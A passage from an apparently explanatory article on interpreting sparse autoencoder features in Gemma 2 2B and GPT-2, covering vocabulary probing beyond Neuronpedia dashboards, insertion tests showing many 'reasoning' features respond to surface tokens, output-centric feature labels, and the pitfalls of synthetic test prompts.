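The better reason to probe is to find activations that a dashboard doesn't show, since these savings are small for most researchers. If Neuronpedia already hosts a dashboard for the feature, someone else has run the corpus pass. The agent also uses a lot of compute. When it started from Neuronpedia's examples, it used about 758,000 tokens per feature, mostly with a language model far larger than Gemma 2 2B.

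### Missing from the dashboard or missing from the corpus

The feature with 45 Neuronpedia examples dominated by "the" comes from layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. The first vocabulary scan found 22 tokens that activated it, none of which appeared in any of the 45 examples. "InThe" had the strongest activation, at 40.25, followed by "inthe" at 29. The Italian words "Nei", "Nella" and "Nel" reached between 15 and 22, and the tokens also included related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. The three Italian words mean "in the", so the feature may respond to that meaning across languages. The English examples could fit this interpretation if "in" usually came before "the".

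Another layer 18 feature did not fire on any of the 255,994 tokens when each followed only the marker. When the agent put "Despite" before each candidate, 39 tokens activated the feature, including "soundness", "flawless", "manageable" and "reassurance". A list of single words could not have revealed this pattern, because the feature fires only when something favourable follows "Despite".

Liu and colleagues found that a layer 6 feature activated strongly on "endforeach", a PHP keyword that ends a loop. It was the strongest or second-strongest token in all six templates, but it didn't appear in the feature's Neuronpedia examples.

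The keyword may still be in the corpus, because a dashboard shows only a few of the passages that activate a feature. If 1% of those passages contain a particular word, a random sample of 45 has a 64% chance of containing none of them. A list of the top-activating passages will never include the word if it activates the feature only moderately.

A text search for "endforeach" can settle the question. If the word doesn't occur in the searched text, the corpus lacked the evidence. If it occurs and activates the feature, the corpus contained the evidence but the dashboard didn't show it. If it occurs and the feature stays inactive, the activation probably depended on the artificial template. Searching a few million saved tokens takes seconds, and only the passages that contain the word need to go through the model.

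### Adding suspicious words to ordinary text

Besides probing for new trigger tokens, researchers can test a feature's label by inserting known triggers into unrelated text. If a feature labeled "reasoning" fires on a recipe after someone scatters "wait" and "therefore" through it, the feature probably responds to those words rather than to reasoning.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on features that other selection methods would identify as reasoning features. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they picked the 100 features that most clearly separated worked reasoning from ordinary text. They found the tokens and short phrases with the highest average activations for each feature in the reasoning text, then inserted a few of these into ordinary passages. In one version,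 they put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the passage or used them to replace random words.

The measure of the effect was

d = (average activation with insertions − average without) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation pools both sets of passages. Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination had a d of at least 0.2. This is a low bar, and each feature counted by its best result from several kinds of insertion. For the three main models, between 23% and 66% of features had a d of at least 0.8, usually considered a large effect.

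The researchers then examined 248 of the features that had not responded to insertions. For each feature, Gemini 3 Pro wrote text that contained no reasoning but might activate the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning to try to stop it from firing. It classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features. Many fired on openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", even when no reasoning followed.

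This is good evidence that a feature can separate two datasets without representing the difference the researcher cares about, but it doesn't show how often the labels would be wrong in practice. The model had up to ten rounds to find a few counterexamples, and a persistent search might find exceptions to many useful labels. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning could be spread across many features, which a test of single features would miss.

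### Watching the model's output

A feature's effect on the output provides evidence that doesn't depend on finding text that activates it. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared labels from three sources: the passages that activate the feature most strongly, the tokens it promotes and suppresses, and the tokens whose scores changed most when they held the feature at a high value on 32 short random prompts. Unlike the dashboard's list of promoted tokens, the third source accounts for the layers between the feature and the output.

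The researchers tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers separately amplified the feature and two random features while the model containing them generated text. A judge then used the label to pick which of the three sets of text came from the labeled feature, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

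Labels from the strongest passages usually did better on the input test, and the other labels usually did better on the output test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points, but some were much smaller. For example, on the output test for Gemma 2's residual stream features, labels from the strongest passages passed 49.2% of the time, and labels from promoted and suppressed tokens passed 56.5%. Combining the evidence improved results on both tests, and for Gemma 2 the gain over the best single source was 6 to 10 points.

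What a feature promotes can be quite different from what activates it. Liu and colleagues studied 215 features with well-supported descriptions of both, and judged that the two descriptions had the same core meaning for only 29% of the features. One feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Another responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". A label based only on promoted tokens would give the wrong idea of when either feature fires.

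The tokens a feature promotes can still suggest text that might activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma 2 2B features with no known activations on Neuronpedia and used each feature's output evidence to build about 1,600 prompts, some of them sentences and others combinations of tokens. In this sample, 62% of the residual stream features and 9% of the MLP features activated on at least one of their prompts. Many features that look dead on a dashboard can therefore fire, although 1,600 prompts with random tokens might also have activated some of them.

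### Where made-up text misleads

In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt that activated the "dead" feature was just the beginning-of-sequence marker and one token. That token may be common in the corpus but rarely come first. A search of 36,864 prompts has only 36,864 positions directly after the marker, so at least 86% of Gemma's vocabulary can't have appeared there. A feature that fires only in that position may be real but almost irrelevant to ordinary text, where nearly every token has many others before it.

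Short templates also miss features that need more context. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) ran each token through GPT-2 on its own and found that 24% of the features in a layer 8 SAE never fired. Some also stayed inactive on all of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these seemed to have more interesting meanings than the rest. Gemma's vocabulary gives about 65 billion pairs of tokens, so testing every combination isn't practical and someone has to guess a useful opening such as "Despite".

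Unusual text can distort a feature's label even when it does activate the feature. "InThe" is the strongest trigger found for the multilingual feature, but "in the" appears far more often in the text a model processes. A label used for monitoring should give more weight to common triggers, which requires counting how often each one occurs and activates the feature in real text. Rare triggers may matter more to someone looking for inputs that could cause unexpected behaviour.

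A writing model can also test only the possibilities it generates. For the multilingual feature, the label "Italian prepositional articles" had perfect coverage and rejection, although the Neuronpedia examples were mostly about an English word. The test prompts came from the label, so they could show that Italian articles activate the feature and that some related text doesn't, but not what share of the feature's activations are Italian.

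Model-generated passages also tend to be repetitive. Tian and colleagues found that 27.9% of pairs of generated passages for the same feature shared a run of at least two tokens, compared with 18.0% of pairs of real examples. Ten generated passages may therefore contain less evidence than ten from different documents. A label revised using generated text should still be tested on a random sample of the corpus passages that activate the feature, including those unlike anything the agent thought to test.
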